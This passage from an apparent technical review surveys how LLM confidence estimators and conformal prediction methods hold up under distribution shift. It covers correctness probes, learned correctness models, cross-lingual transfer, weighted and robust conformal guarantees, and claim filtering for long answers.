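Studies of probes are hard to compare because they test different shifts. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes, usually with 1,800 training examples, and made the training data less similar to the test data in stages. They measured ranking with the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as a system rejects the least confident ones. PRR is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Like AUROC, it does not measure calibration.

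The table gives PRR for Llama-3.1-8B. Sequence probability, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, needs no training, so it is the same in every column.

| Estimator | Same dataset | Other datasets, mixed tasks | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on middle layer, short answers | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
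| Probe on last layer, short answers | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Two-layer attention-based probe, short answers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Sequence probability, short answers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Probe on middle layer, long answers | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe does better than sequence probability on familiar data but worse on all other data. The other probes' negative scores probably understate their performance, since each score comes from a single training run. On one dataset, the last-layer probe scored −0.33 in one run, but its average over five runs was −0.02, which is about chance.

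The choice of layer matters much more under shift than on familiar data. Azizian and colleagues tested only the last layer and one at 75% of the model's depth, not the middle layers, which held up best here. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern for calibration within familiar domains. Across five open models, ECE was lowest for probes on intermediate layers, typically 16 to 24, and often rose in the final layers.

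The size of the drop also depends on how the answers are graded. The figures in the table use AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model graded the answers instead, the middle-layer probe trained on several datasets from a different task kept 71% of its PRR on short answers, compared with 56% under AlignScore. On long answers, its PRR was 0.14 in three of the four shifted settings, which is weak but no longer close to zero.

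In a small check, AlignScore agreed well with human preferences on short answers (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only weakly on news summaries (0.32, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.56). Poor labels may therefore explain part of the collapse on long answers.

Stacey and colleagues then built a hybrid that relies more on sequence probability the further an answer's hidden states are from the training data. In the three most shifted settings, the hybrid's PRR on short answers was 0.57, the same as sequence probability alone, so the probe added nothing measurable. The hybrid fails on long answers, where sequence probability is no better than chance. It also combines ranks, so its output is not the probability that an answer is correct.

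### An estimator that reads the answer

Unlike a small probe, a fine-tuned language model can use its own knowledge to check an answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether a model's answer was correct from the question, the model's name and its full response. They used eight models' responses to MMLU questions as training data, roughly 10,000 per model.

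The estimator transferred well to models whose answers it was not trained on. For Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876 and an ECE of 0.017, better than an estimator trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers (0.853 and 0.026). For Qwen3-32B, a stronger model than the estimator, it did about as well as an estimator trained on Qwen3-32B's own answers.

Transferring the estimator to a new dataset preserved its ranking of answers but not its calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its AUROC was 0.896, nearly the same as that of an estimator trained on TriviaQA (0.895). But its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained estimator. Fitting a recalibration map on 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 answers, repaired most of this error, lowering ECE to 0.031 and leaving AUROC at 0.896.

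Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input to find out what the estimator was using. The estimator's accuracy fell when they replaced the full response with the chosen option, which shows that the wording carries information. It fell again when they removed the option too, which shows that the estimator also draws on its own knowledge of the subject. Subject knowledge can matter more than whether the estimator itself produced the answer. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did, although the two were about equal when neither was given the answers.

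That explanation also implies that when a question is too hard for the estimator, the estimator can rely only on patterns in wording and in the kinds of question models tend to get wrong. MMLU and TriviaQA largely test facts that an 8-billion-parameter model may know, so the result is less informative about fields such as specialist medicine.

### From mathematics to factual questions

Reinforcement learning on mathematics produces many labelled answers, because a program checks each one to calculate the reward. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses these answers to train CoCal, a small four-layer network that predicts correctness from the final-layer hidden states of the model being trained. One version of CoCal uses a target of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The other keeps 0 for wrong answers, but its target for a right answer is the share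 of sampled answers to the same question that were right.

CoCal was tested with Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems and five of factual questions. The AUROC of CoCal's first version fell from 0.896 on mathematics to 0.726 on factual questions, while the second version's ECE hardly changed, from 0.103 to 0.104. Calibration seems to have worsened less than ranking, unlike in the transfer from MMLU to TriviaQA.

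The ECE is less impressive than it looks, because a constant score of 0.31, the model's average accuracy on the factual questions, would have had an average ECE of about 0.12 over the five sets. CoCal was still useful, since it had no labels from which to find that constant, yet its mean confidence fell from 0.59 on mathematics to 0.35 on SQuAD, where accuracy was 0.32.

Some of this may be luck, because the training targets lower confidence, which happens to help on harder questions. If a model solves a problem in a share μ of attempts, the second version's average target for that problem is μ², which is less than μ unless μ is 0 or 1. On WebQuestions, the easiest of the factual sets, mean confidence was 0.44, below the accuracy of 0.57.

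A matched comparison gives stronger evidence that CoCal's training data helps. A network with the same design and targets, trained on as many answers to the same problems but only from the finished model, had an ECE of 0.120 on mathematics and 0.176 on factual questions. CoCal's training data also included mistakes from earlier stages of the model's training, which may be why its advantage grew on the new domain. Agreement among ten sampled answers was still slightly better than CoCal at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.739, but its ECE was 0.322.

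### Across languages

Translation changes a model's hidden states while keeping the questions the same. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on French questions and answers and tested it on five other languages. The probe's input is a weighted average of all the layers, with weights learned in training. The questions came from MKQA, which contains translated search queries, and Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU. From Global-MMLU, they kept only questions that work without answer options.

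The table compares several transferred estimators with ones trained on the target itself. The language results are for Qwen3-8B.

| Transfer | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on target | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues: eight models to Qwen3-32B | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Xiao and colleagues: MMLU to TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
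| Kyriakou and colleagues: French to Spanish, MKQA | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Kyriakou and colleagues: French to Japanese, MKQA | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Kyriakou and colleagues: French to English, Global-MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Kyriakou and colleagues: French to Russian, Global-MMLU | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Ranking broadly worsened with linguistic distance. Spanish lost almost nothing and Japanese lost the most on MKQA, though Russian did about as well there as with its own probe. Across all language pairs, by contrast, Kyriakou and colleagues report that calibration transferred best when the model's accuracy was similar in both languages, which they attribute to a smaller label shift.

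Among Afrin and Shihab's judges, by contrast, the accuracy gap was only weakly related to the effect of a borrowed recalibration map. One likely reason is that translated questions keep the same content and format, so accuracy is among the few things that differ, whereas summarization and mathematics differ in almost every way. The outcome measures also differed. Kyriakou and colleagues compared the probes' calibration errors, while Afrin and Shihab compared changes in Brier score after recalibration.

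Similar accuracy does not guarantee that calibration will transfer, even between languages. On Global-MMLU, the model got 27% of questions right in French, 40% in English and 22% in Russian, yet the French probe was far better calibrated on English than on Russian. Label shift cannot explain most of the 26-point rise in ECE from French to Russian, because by the odds correction, a fall in the base rate from 27% to 22% lowers the accuracy at any given score by at most 7 percentage points. The rest of the rise must have another cause, probably a change in the hidden states that pushed the probe's scores up.

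### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how much the tasks differ. Transfer succeeded most clearly between models answering the same kind of question, between two tests of knowledge, and between closely related languages. Probes trained on trivia did badly on mathematics.

But distance is not the only factor. Stacey and colleagues found that a middle-layer probe did better on short answers after training on several datasets from a different task (0.35) than after training on the same number of examples from one dataset of the same task (0.26). The variety may have stopped the probe from relying on peculiarities of one dataset. CoCal's matched comparison points the same way.

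Xiao and colleagues' estimator, trained on eight models, also beat estimators trained on one model each, by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. This is weaker evidence that variety helps, because their estimator had eight times as many training examples as each of the others. Probes trained on six datasets also failed to predict the seventh, which shows that a varied mixture can still lack what a new task requires.

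A probe can also learn a shortcut. If long answers are usually wrong in the training data, a probe can do well there by detecting length, but fail on a dataset where length is unrelated to correctness. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) designed labels to prevent this.

1. Collect right and wrong answers from the model.
2. Append the word "True" or "False" to each, so that both words are equally common after right and wrong answers.
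3. Train the probe to predict whether the appended word is accurate.

Length, style or the appended word alone now predicts the label no better than chance, so the probe has to combine the word with whatever information about correctness the hidden states contain.

When trained on TriviaQA, these probes had a higher AUROC than ordinary ones in five of six transfers to new question sets, across three small models. For Gemma-2-2b, their AUROC was 0.745 on HaluEval and 0.653 on PopQA, compared with 0.654 and 0.541 for the ordinary probe. The ordinary probe was slightly better on TriviaQA itself (0.769 against 0.759). It would explain this reversal if the ordinary probe had learned a shortcut.

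The two kinds of probe differ in both their labels and the tokens at which they read hidden states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. For Qwen2.5-3B, the ordinary probe was already much worse on TriviaQA (0.615 against 0.732), so its lower score on HaluEval is weak evidence about shortcuts. The balanced design also trains the probe on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so its output would need correcting before it could be used as a probability on a dataset where the model is right 20% of the time.

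Finally, estimators can differ in what they are supposed to predict. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* trains linear probes that read only the question and predict μ, the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. It measures μ from 100 samples per question. For any set of such scores, the expected Brier scores against a single answer and against μ are related by

Brier (single answer) = Brier (μ) + average of μ(1 − μ).

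If a model answers each question correctly in half of its attempts, a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0 against the model's success rate on each question (μ) but 0.25 against the correctness of single answers. A probe can therefore look excellent in one study and useless in another even if it transfers equally well in both.

Predicting μ also makes the estimator depend on how the model generates its answers, including the sampling temperature, which controls their randomness and is unrelated to the temperature in recalibration. Changing the sampling temperature did little harm for Olmo-3-7B on TriviaQA. The probe's Brier score was 0.110 at the recommended setting of 0.6 and 0.132 at 0.15, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

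## Coverage guarantees without exchangeability

A conformal set only has to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, whereas a recalibration map or a learned estimator has to output an accurate probability for every answer. Split conformal prediction guarantees that rate if calibration and test examples are exchangeable, but they generally are not when the domain changes. Statisticians have developed three kinds of guarantee for this case. The first restores exact coverage if the developer knows the density ratio. The second limits how much coverage can fall under a shift. The third uses larger sets to maintain the chosen rate under every shift up to a specified size.

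### Exact coverage with known density ratios

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replaced exchangeability with a weaker condition. Examples z_1, …, z_{n+1} are weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

f(z_1, …, z_{n+1}) = w_1(z_1) ⋯ w_{n+1}(z_{n+1}) · g(z_1, …, z_{n+1}),

where g does not depend on the order of its inputs. If every weight function equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Under covariate shift, n independent source examples and one target example meet the condition. The weight function is 1 for the source examples and the density ratio w(x) for the target example.

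To build a set for a new input x, the method gives each calibration score a share of probability mass,

p_i = w(x_i) / [Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)].

The new input gets the share w(x) / [Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)] of the total mass. Its score is unknown because the right answer is unknown, so the method puts this share at infinity. The threshold is the smallest value with at least 1 − α of the mass at or below it. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

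Suppose the nine calibration scores are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The five lowest come from history questions, with weight 1, and the four highest come from chemistry questions, with weight 3. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because any constant factor cancels. The new question is about chemistry, so it also has weight 3, and the weights add up to 5 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 3 = 20.

| Score | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | ∞ |
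|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 5 × 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mass at or below | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

For 80% coverage, the unweighted threshold is 0.8, but the weighted one is 0.9 because only 70% of the mass is at or below 0.8. For 90% coverage, the unweighted threshold is 0.9 and the weighted one is infinite, so the set contains every answer, which is valid but useless. A new history question has a weight of 1, which makes the total 18. Then 17/18 of the mass is at or below 0.9, so the weighted threshold for 90% coverage is finite.

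A 90% set contains every answer whenever the new input's weight is more than a ninth of the sum of the calibration weights. In the earlier case where only 2 of 100 source questions were about chemistry, each chemistry question had a weight of 45 and the weights added up to 100, so every new chemistry question would get the full set. If the weights are correct, a shortage of relevant data makes conformal sets larger. It also makes recalibrated scores unreliable, but the scores don't show this, because a weighted recalibration map fitted to the same data would still output a precise-looking number.

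The proof changes one step of the usual rank argument. If we see all n + 1 examples without knowing which one came from the target, each is equally likely to be the target example under exchangeability, but under weighted exchangeability the probability is proportional to the example's weight.

Suppose one question is drawn from a source that is half history and half chemistry, and another from a target that is 10% history and 90% chemistry. One of the two questions is history and the other is chemistry. The chance that history came from the source and chemistry from the target is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The chemistry question is therefore the target example with probability 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, which equals its weight (0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8) divided by the total weight of 2.

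The new score thus behaves like a random draw from the weighted scores, and such a draw is at or below the 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Moving the new score to infinity cannot reduce coverage, because doing so can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged. But coverage can exceed the target by more than in the unweighted case, because a single score may have a large weight.

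Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, and created a covariate shift by resampling. Unweighted 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted examples. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by a domain classifier. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more from trial to trial than coverage without a shift, because weighting reduced the effective sample size. Unweighted intervals calibrated on that smaller number of examples varied about as much. The density ratio was easy to estimate in this test because the data had only five input features.

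For text, the density ratio can depend on something much simpler than the full input if the developer knows what changed. Tibshirani and colleagues give an example in which ancestry affects genes, and genes affect life expectancy. If only the mix of ancestries changes, the density ratio for ancestry equals the ratio for the full genetic data. Likewise, if the mix of question subjects changes but the distribution of questions within each subject does not, weights based on the subject alone are exact.

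### Label shift

Under label shift, the weight w(y) is the frequency of label y in the target divided by its frequency in the source, so it depends on the true label, which is unknown for a new input. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* solves this by testing each candidate label against its own threshold, using the candidate's weight for the mass at infinity.

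Suppose the five lowest of the nine scores belong to healthy patients, with weight 1, and the four highest to sick patients, with weight 3. At 90% coverage, the threshold for "healthy" is 0.9 and the threshold for "sick" is infinite. Every prediction set therefore includes "sick", and also "healthy" if that label's score is at most 0.9.

Coverage is exact with the true weights, but when the weights are estimated from unlabelled target data, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. On a wine-quality dataset with artificially changed class frequencies, estimated weights gave slightly lower coverage than true ones, but both did much better than no correction.

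Another method needs no weights or target data. It computes a separate threshold for each label from the calibration examples with that label. Label shift leaves P(X | Y) unchanged, so examples with the same label remain exchangeable across domains. Each label therefore has at least 90% coverage, and so does any mixture of labels. The method needs more calibration data, because a finite 90% threshold requires at least nine examples of every label, and its prediction sets tend to be larger when the classes overlap. It suits tasks with a short, fixed list of labels, such as diagnosis or sentiment, better than open-ended questions.

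### A limit on the loss for any shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, make no assumption about the type of shift. The developer gives each calibration example a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1, with higher weights for examples that seem closer to the target. The new example has a weight of 1, and the threshold is again a weighted quantile with the new example's mass at infinity. The guarantee is

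coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ_i w_i d_i / (1 + Σ_i w_i).

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all n + 1 scores and the joint distribution after swapping calibration example i with the new example. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the examples are independent, d_i is at most twice the total variation distance between the score distributions of example i and the new example.

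The argument has four steps.

1. Choose one of the n + 1 positions at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and swap the example there with the new one.
2. Call a score extreme if it is above the weighted 1 − α quantile of the whole list. In any list of numbers, the extreme scores carry at most a share α of the weight.
3. The set misses the right answer only if the chosen position holds an extreme score after the swap.
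4. If swaps made no difference to the distribution, this would happen with probability at most α. A swap with example i can change the probability of any event by at most d_i, so the chance of a miss is at most α plus the weighted average of the distances.

None of these steps assumes covariate shift, label shift or even independence. If there is no shift, every d_i is 0 and coverage is at least 1 − α for any fixed weights. Density-ratio weighting lacks this guarantee, since badly estimated weights can reduce coverage even when source and target are the same.

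Fixed weights help most when the calibration data come from several domains. Suppose 100 examples have a score distribution at distance 0.02 from the target's, and another 100 are at distance 0.30. With equal weights, the coverage loss is at most 2 × (100 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.30) / 201 ≈ 0.32, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 58%. Giving the distant domain a weight of 0 limits the loss to 0.04. Giving every example a weight of 0 limits it to zero, but puts all the mass at infinity, so the prediction set contains every answer. Calibration examples from a single source are all the same distance from the target, so lowering their weights can improve the bound only by putting more mass at infinity.

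The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example, 90% sets covered all easy questions and 80% of hard ones. Raising the share of hard questions from 50% to 80% lowered coverage by 6 points. If easy and hard questions never have the same scores, every d_i is 0.3 and the bound allows a loss of about 30 points.

A developer also cannot calculate the bound from unlabelled data, because d_i depends on the score of the right answer, and unlabelled data does not show which candidate answer is right. Comparing the questions does not reliably show the distance either. Score distributions can be similar for two subjects that share no questions, and can differ between user populations whose identical questions have different right answers. With labelled target examples, a developer could estimate the distance, but could also calibrate on those examples directly.

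The method instead requires a rough idea of which examples are closest to the target. For data that drift over time, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with age, such as 0.99 per step. With that factor, if the distribution moves by at most ε per step in total variation, coverage falls by at most 2ε / (1 − 0.99), which is 2 percentage points for ε = 0.0001. If the distribution changed suddenly k steps ago, coverage falls by at most 0.99^k, or about 5 percentage points after 300 steps.

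Barber and colleagues tested such weights on 2.5 years of Australian electricity data with a target coverage of 90%. The weights raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, coverage was close to 90% with or without the weights.

An election forecast is closer to a change of domain. The calibration data came from 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone, and the test data from 1,957 counties elsewhere. Weights based on demographic similarity in 2016 raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0%. This was still 8 points short of the target, and the theory could not have predicted the size of the shortfall.

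### Protection against every shift up to a chosen size

A developer can instead choose how large a shift to guard against and raise the threshold until coverage holds in the worst case. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives a formula for shifts measured by total variation distance. If a threshold covers a share β of source examples, and the target's score distribution is within distance r of the source's, coverage on the target is at least max(0, β − r). Guaranteeing 80% coverage for r = 0.1 therefore requires the ordinary 90% threshold. With the nine calibration scores, this raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. Guaranteeing 90% for any r above 0.1 would require more than 100% coverage on the source, so only the set of all answers qualifies.

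Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, derive the same kind of rule for a family of measures called f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the density ratio. They prove that the worst-case threshold is always an ordinary quantile at a higher level. The level depends on f, the radius ρ and α, but not on the scores. For f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the divergence is half the variance of the density ratio w, and the worst-case coverage is

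β − √(2ρ · β(1 − β)), or zero if this is negative.

When the share of history questions falls from 50% to 10%, the variance of w is 2ρ = 0.64. A set with 90% coverage on the source could have as little as 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 66% on the target. Keeping 90% coverage in the worst case requires the 98.8% quantile, which takes at least 81 calibration examples instead of nine.

The total variation distance for this shift is 0.4, so a guarantee based on total variation would be useless. Total variation allows part of the target to have scores that never occur in the source, and no finite threshold can guarantee coverage for those. The variance of the density ratio would be infinite in that case, so choosing a finite radius rules it out. The choice of f therefore involves assuming overlap between the source and target scores, though not necessarily between the questions.

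Choosing the radius is harder than computing the threshold. Cauchois and colleagues look for regions of the input space where coverage is poor, among regions that contain at least a minimum share of the calibration data. They then choose a radius large enough to restore coverage there. This is reasonable if the future shift resembles variation in the source, but it cannot predict how a model will perform on a subject absent from the source.

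One test of the method used new images that other researchers had collected by following the original procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary prediction sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images (target 95%) and 80% of the new ImageNet images (target 90%). The robust sets had higher coverage under all three ways of choosing the radius and were not much larger. Since the new images closely resembled the old ones, these results are evidence only about mild shifts.

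For larger shifts, guarding against all forms of shift at once can be far more conservative than necessary, because part of the shift is visible in unlabelled data. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) uses density ratios to correct the covariate shift and raises the quantile level only to allow for conditional shift. It assumes that, for almost every input, the divergence between the source and target versions of P(Y | X) is at most ρ. The method reduces to that of Tibshirani and colleagues when ρ = 0, and to that of Cauchois and colleagues when the density-ratio weights are all equal.

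Their simulation shows how much separating the two shifts can lower the required quantile level. The conditional shift was small, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01, while the covariate shift had a divergence of up to 0.64. Allowing for the conditional shift alone raises the quantile level from 90% to 93.7%, but allowing for both raises it to about 99.994%. A finite threshold at that level requires about 17,000 calibration examples, and the simulation had only 1,000, which explains why many intervals from the method of Cauchois and colleagues were infinitely long. Density-ratio weights alone gave less than 90% coverage, while the combined method gave close to 90% when the radius was set correctly.

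Ai and Ren found the same pattern when they predicted incomes in South Dakota with a model and calibration data from New York. They still had to choose ρ, and they suggest estimating an upper limit for it from a few labelled target examples or reporting the sets for several values. The weights also have to be accurate, since without conditional shift, errors in the weights can lower coverage by up to half their average absolute size.

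### What each guarantee assumes

The table compares the methods for a target coverage of 1 − α.

| Method | Assumptions | Target data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio weights | Covariate shift, overlap, correct weights | Unlabelled inputs | At least 1 − α |
| Label weights | Label shift, every target label present in the source, correct weights | Unlabelled inputs | At least 1 − α |
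| Separate threshold for each label | Label shift | None | At least 1 − α for every label |
| Fixed weights | None about the shift | None | At least 1 − α minus an unknown loss |
| Robust threshold | Shift within the chosen radius | None, but labels help to set the radius | At least 1 − α |
| Density-ratio weights and robust threshold | Overlap, correct weights, conditional shift within the radius | Unlabelled inputs; labels help to set the radius | At least 1 − α |

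Each method's guarantee depends on something the developer cannot determine from unlabelled data. This is the type of shift for the weighted methods, the radius for the robust methods, and the size of the coverage loss for fixed weights. A robust threshold is probably the most useful choice when the developer expects a modest shift of unknown type, and density-ratio weights are probably the most useful when the main shift is a known change in the mix of questions.

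### Is coverage easier to transfer than calibration?

Under covariate shift, weighted recalibration and weighted conformal prediction require the same density ratios and the same overlap. Coverage is still easier to transfer, mainly because a developer can compensate for uncertainty about the target by raising the threshold, which enlarges the sets and never reduces coverage. Confidence scores have no equivalent safe adjustment, since a score that is too low is as miscalibrated as one that is too high. For example, a set of all answers is valid on any target, but a constant confidence score is calibrated only if it equals the target accuracy, which the developer does not know.

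Coverage is also a single average, whereas calibration requires accuracy to match confidence at every score. In the history and chemistry example, weighting left an effective sample size of 61, which is enough to estimate a 90% coverage rate with a standard error of about 4 points. If the same examples were spread evenly over ten confidence bins, the accuracy in each bin would have a standard error of about 18 points.

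The advantage is smaller if the aim is only a low average calibration error. Each prediction contributes a term between −1 and 1 to the sum inside ECE, so binned ECE can rise by at most 2d if the joint distribution of confidence and correctness moves by a total variation distance d. Barber and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for coverage, and the two are equally hard to calculate without target labels.

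Sets and probabilities can be compared directly under label shift, because *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* reweights both. With true weights, the sets keep their coverage however large the shift. For binned probabilities, the paper bounds the target error at 2κ times the source error, where κ is the largest label weight divided by the smallest. If accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, the weights are 0.625 for correct answers and 2.5 for wrong ones, so κ = 4 and the bound is eight times the source error. In this example, the odds correction can magnify an error up to fourfold. The magnification is greatest at scores close to 1, where systems most often accept answers automatically.

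Prediction sets transfer more easily than calibration, but which is the better choice depends on the task. The paper recommends prediction sets when there are many labels, because calibrating the whole vector of probabilities then takes too much data. With two labels it favours calibration, because a set that contains both is uninformative. Estimating a language model's confidence in its own answer is a two-label problem, since the answer is either correct or wrong. A cautious threshold would often return both labels, so coverage is most useful for language models when the set consists of candidate answers.

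## Prediction sets and filtered answers from language models under shift

For a multiple-choice question, a conformal prediction set is a list of options. For long written answers, which have no fixed options to list, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed a method in 2024 that deletes doubtful claims so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, none of the remaining claims is false. Factuality here means the share of filtered answers with no false claims.

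### How filtering works

1. Split each of n calibration answers into separate claims and label every claim as true or false.
2. Score each claim, with higher scores for claims that seem more likely to be true.
3. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim.
4. Use the n recorded scores to set the threshold, as in split conformal prediction.
5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

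Filtering leaves a false claim in a new answer only if the highest score among that answer's false claims is above the threshold. If the new and calibration answers are exchangeable, the usual rank argument shows that the probability of this is at most α, the chosen error rate.

A filter that deletes every claim meets any factuality target, because an empty answer counts as factual. Similarly, a prediction set that includes every option of a multiple-choice question meets any coverage target. Factuality therefore means little unless the share of claims kept is also reported. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both for three filters with a factuality target of 90%.

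| Filter | Medical answers: factuality | Claims kept | Biographies: factuality | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold (Mohri and Hashimoto) | 90% | 2% | 90% | 1% |
| Threshold that varies with features of the prompt and answer (Cherian and colleagues, 2024) | 90% | 31% | 89% | 11% |
| MACI | 90% | 50% | 90% | 25% |

All three filters are close to the target, but the first deletes nearly everything. MACI, the method of Noh and colleagues, sorts the claims from highest to lowest estimated probability of being true and computes a running product of these probabilities. For probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so a cutoff of 0.8 keeps three claims. If the claims were independent, the product would be the chance that every kept claim is true. MACI sets the cutoff using labelled answers, so the guarantee does not require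 independence. Part of MACI's advantage comes from better claim scores, which combine the judgements of three large language models.

MACI also fits a separate threshold for each group of questions. With a target of 80%, the single threshold gave 84% factuality on medical answers with a low risk of false claims and 73% on those with a high risk, while MACI gave 79% and 80%. If users began asking more high-risk questions, factuality would fall with the single threshold but not with MACI, as long as answers within each group stayed the same.

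### Calibration claims from another model

Filtering is sensitive to the number of false claims in an answer, because one false claim that passes the filter makes the whole answer count as a failure. Suppose each false claim independently has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold. At least one then passes in 10% of answers with five false claims and in 18% of answers with ten. Moving from a domain with five false claims per answer to one with ten would thus lower factuality from 90% to 82%, even if the scorer were as accurate on each claim as before.

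*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on answers that small models wrote with a reference text in the prompt. The tasks were biographies, competition mathematics and search queries. In one condition, the calibration claims came from 50 queries that the tested model had answered, and in the other, from 50 human-labelled examples based on GPT-4's output.

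The factuality of GPT-4's claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large in mathematics. For Qwen3-4B, factuality stayed near the target with some scorers that check whether the reference text supports a claim, but these scorers kept far fewer true claims. The same scorers gave different results with two other small models.

The change of model may not explain the whole drop. People labelled GPT-4's claims, but a language model labelled the test claims, so the standard for counting a claim as true may also have changed. The threshold is also noisy because it was set with 50 calibration examples. Even without a shift, the factuality of a 90% filter would vary by about 4 percentage points between samples of that size.

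In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. A language model wrote these distractors, and the researchers kept only those that the model judged it might have produced itself. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of distractors rose. A very strict target could raise it again, but would also remove many true claims.

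Adding distractors to the calibration answers restored the guarantee only when there were enough of them. With distractors at 25% in the test answers, 10% in the calibration answers was too few. Matching the 25% raised factuality to the target but left many more answers empty. Calibration can make the filter strict enough for a known kind of error, but it cannot improve the scorer's ability to distinguish true claims from convincing false ones.

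### The same questions with different model settings

Coverage can fail even when the questions and the model stay the same, because the scores also depend on how the developer runs the model. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and the temperature that divides the model's logits before it scores the answer options.

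Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the prediction set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.25. The set then contains the first two. If each answer is a single token, halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The same cutoff now leaves only the first option, although the ranking of the options has not changed.

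Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters in 12 settings, which combined three levels of quantization with four temperatures. The table gives averages over the models for a deployed version with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options and CommonsenseQA questions have five.

| Source of the threshold | MMLU-Pro: coverage | Options per set | CommonsenseQA: coverage | Options per set |
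|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting | 90% | 7.1 | 91% | 2.0 |
| Another setting, average | 64% | 4.0 | 83% | 1.4 |
| Another setting, worst case | 51% | 2.6 | 79% | 1.2 |
| Highest threshold of the 12 settings | 92% | 7.5 | 91% | 2.1 |
| Highest threshold among settings that fit the output | 97% | 8.6 | 97% | 3.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, even the valid sets are hardly useful. They hold seven of the ten options, while sets built from random scores would need nine for the same coverage. The method in the last row estimates the deployed setting from the model's output. Its sets are larger than those produced by taking the highest threshold, because it reserves part of the 10% error allowance for mistakes about the setting.

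The direction and size of the failure vary. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four deployed temperatures, mean coverage from mismatched thresholds on MMLU-Pro rose to 84%, probably because thresholds set at a low temperature are too loose at a high one. On DBpedia, where models sort text into 14 categories, coverage under the worst mismatch was 22% for one model and 89% for another.

They conclude that changing either temperature or quantization alone is enough to break coverage. The evidence is clearer for temperature, because the mismatched thresholds in their averages usually came from settings that also differed in temperature. Either change is easier to correct for than a new subject, because the developer can rerun the labelled calibration questions with the new setting and compute a new threshold without any new labels.

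### Reweighting by the meaning of the question

A new subject requires information about the target domain. Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction, a method by Lin and colleagues, gets this information from a batch of unlabelled target questions.

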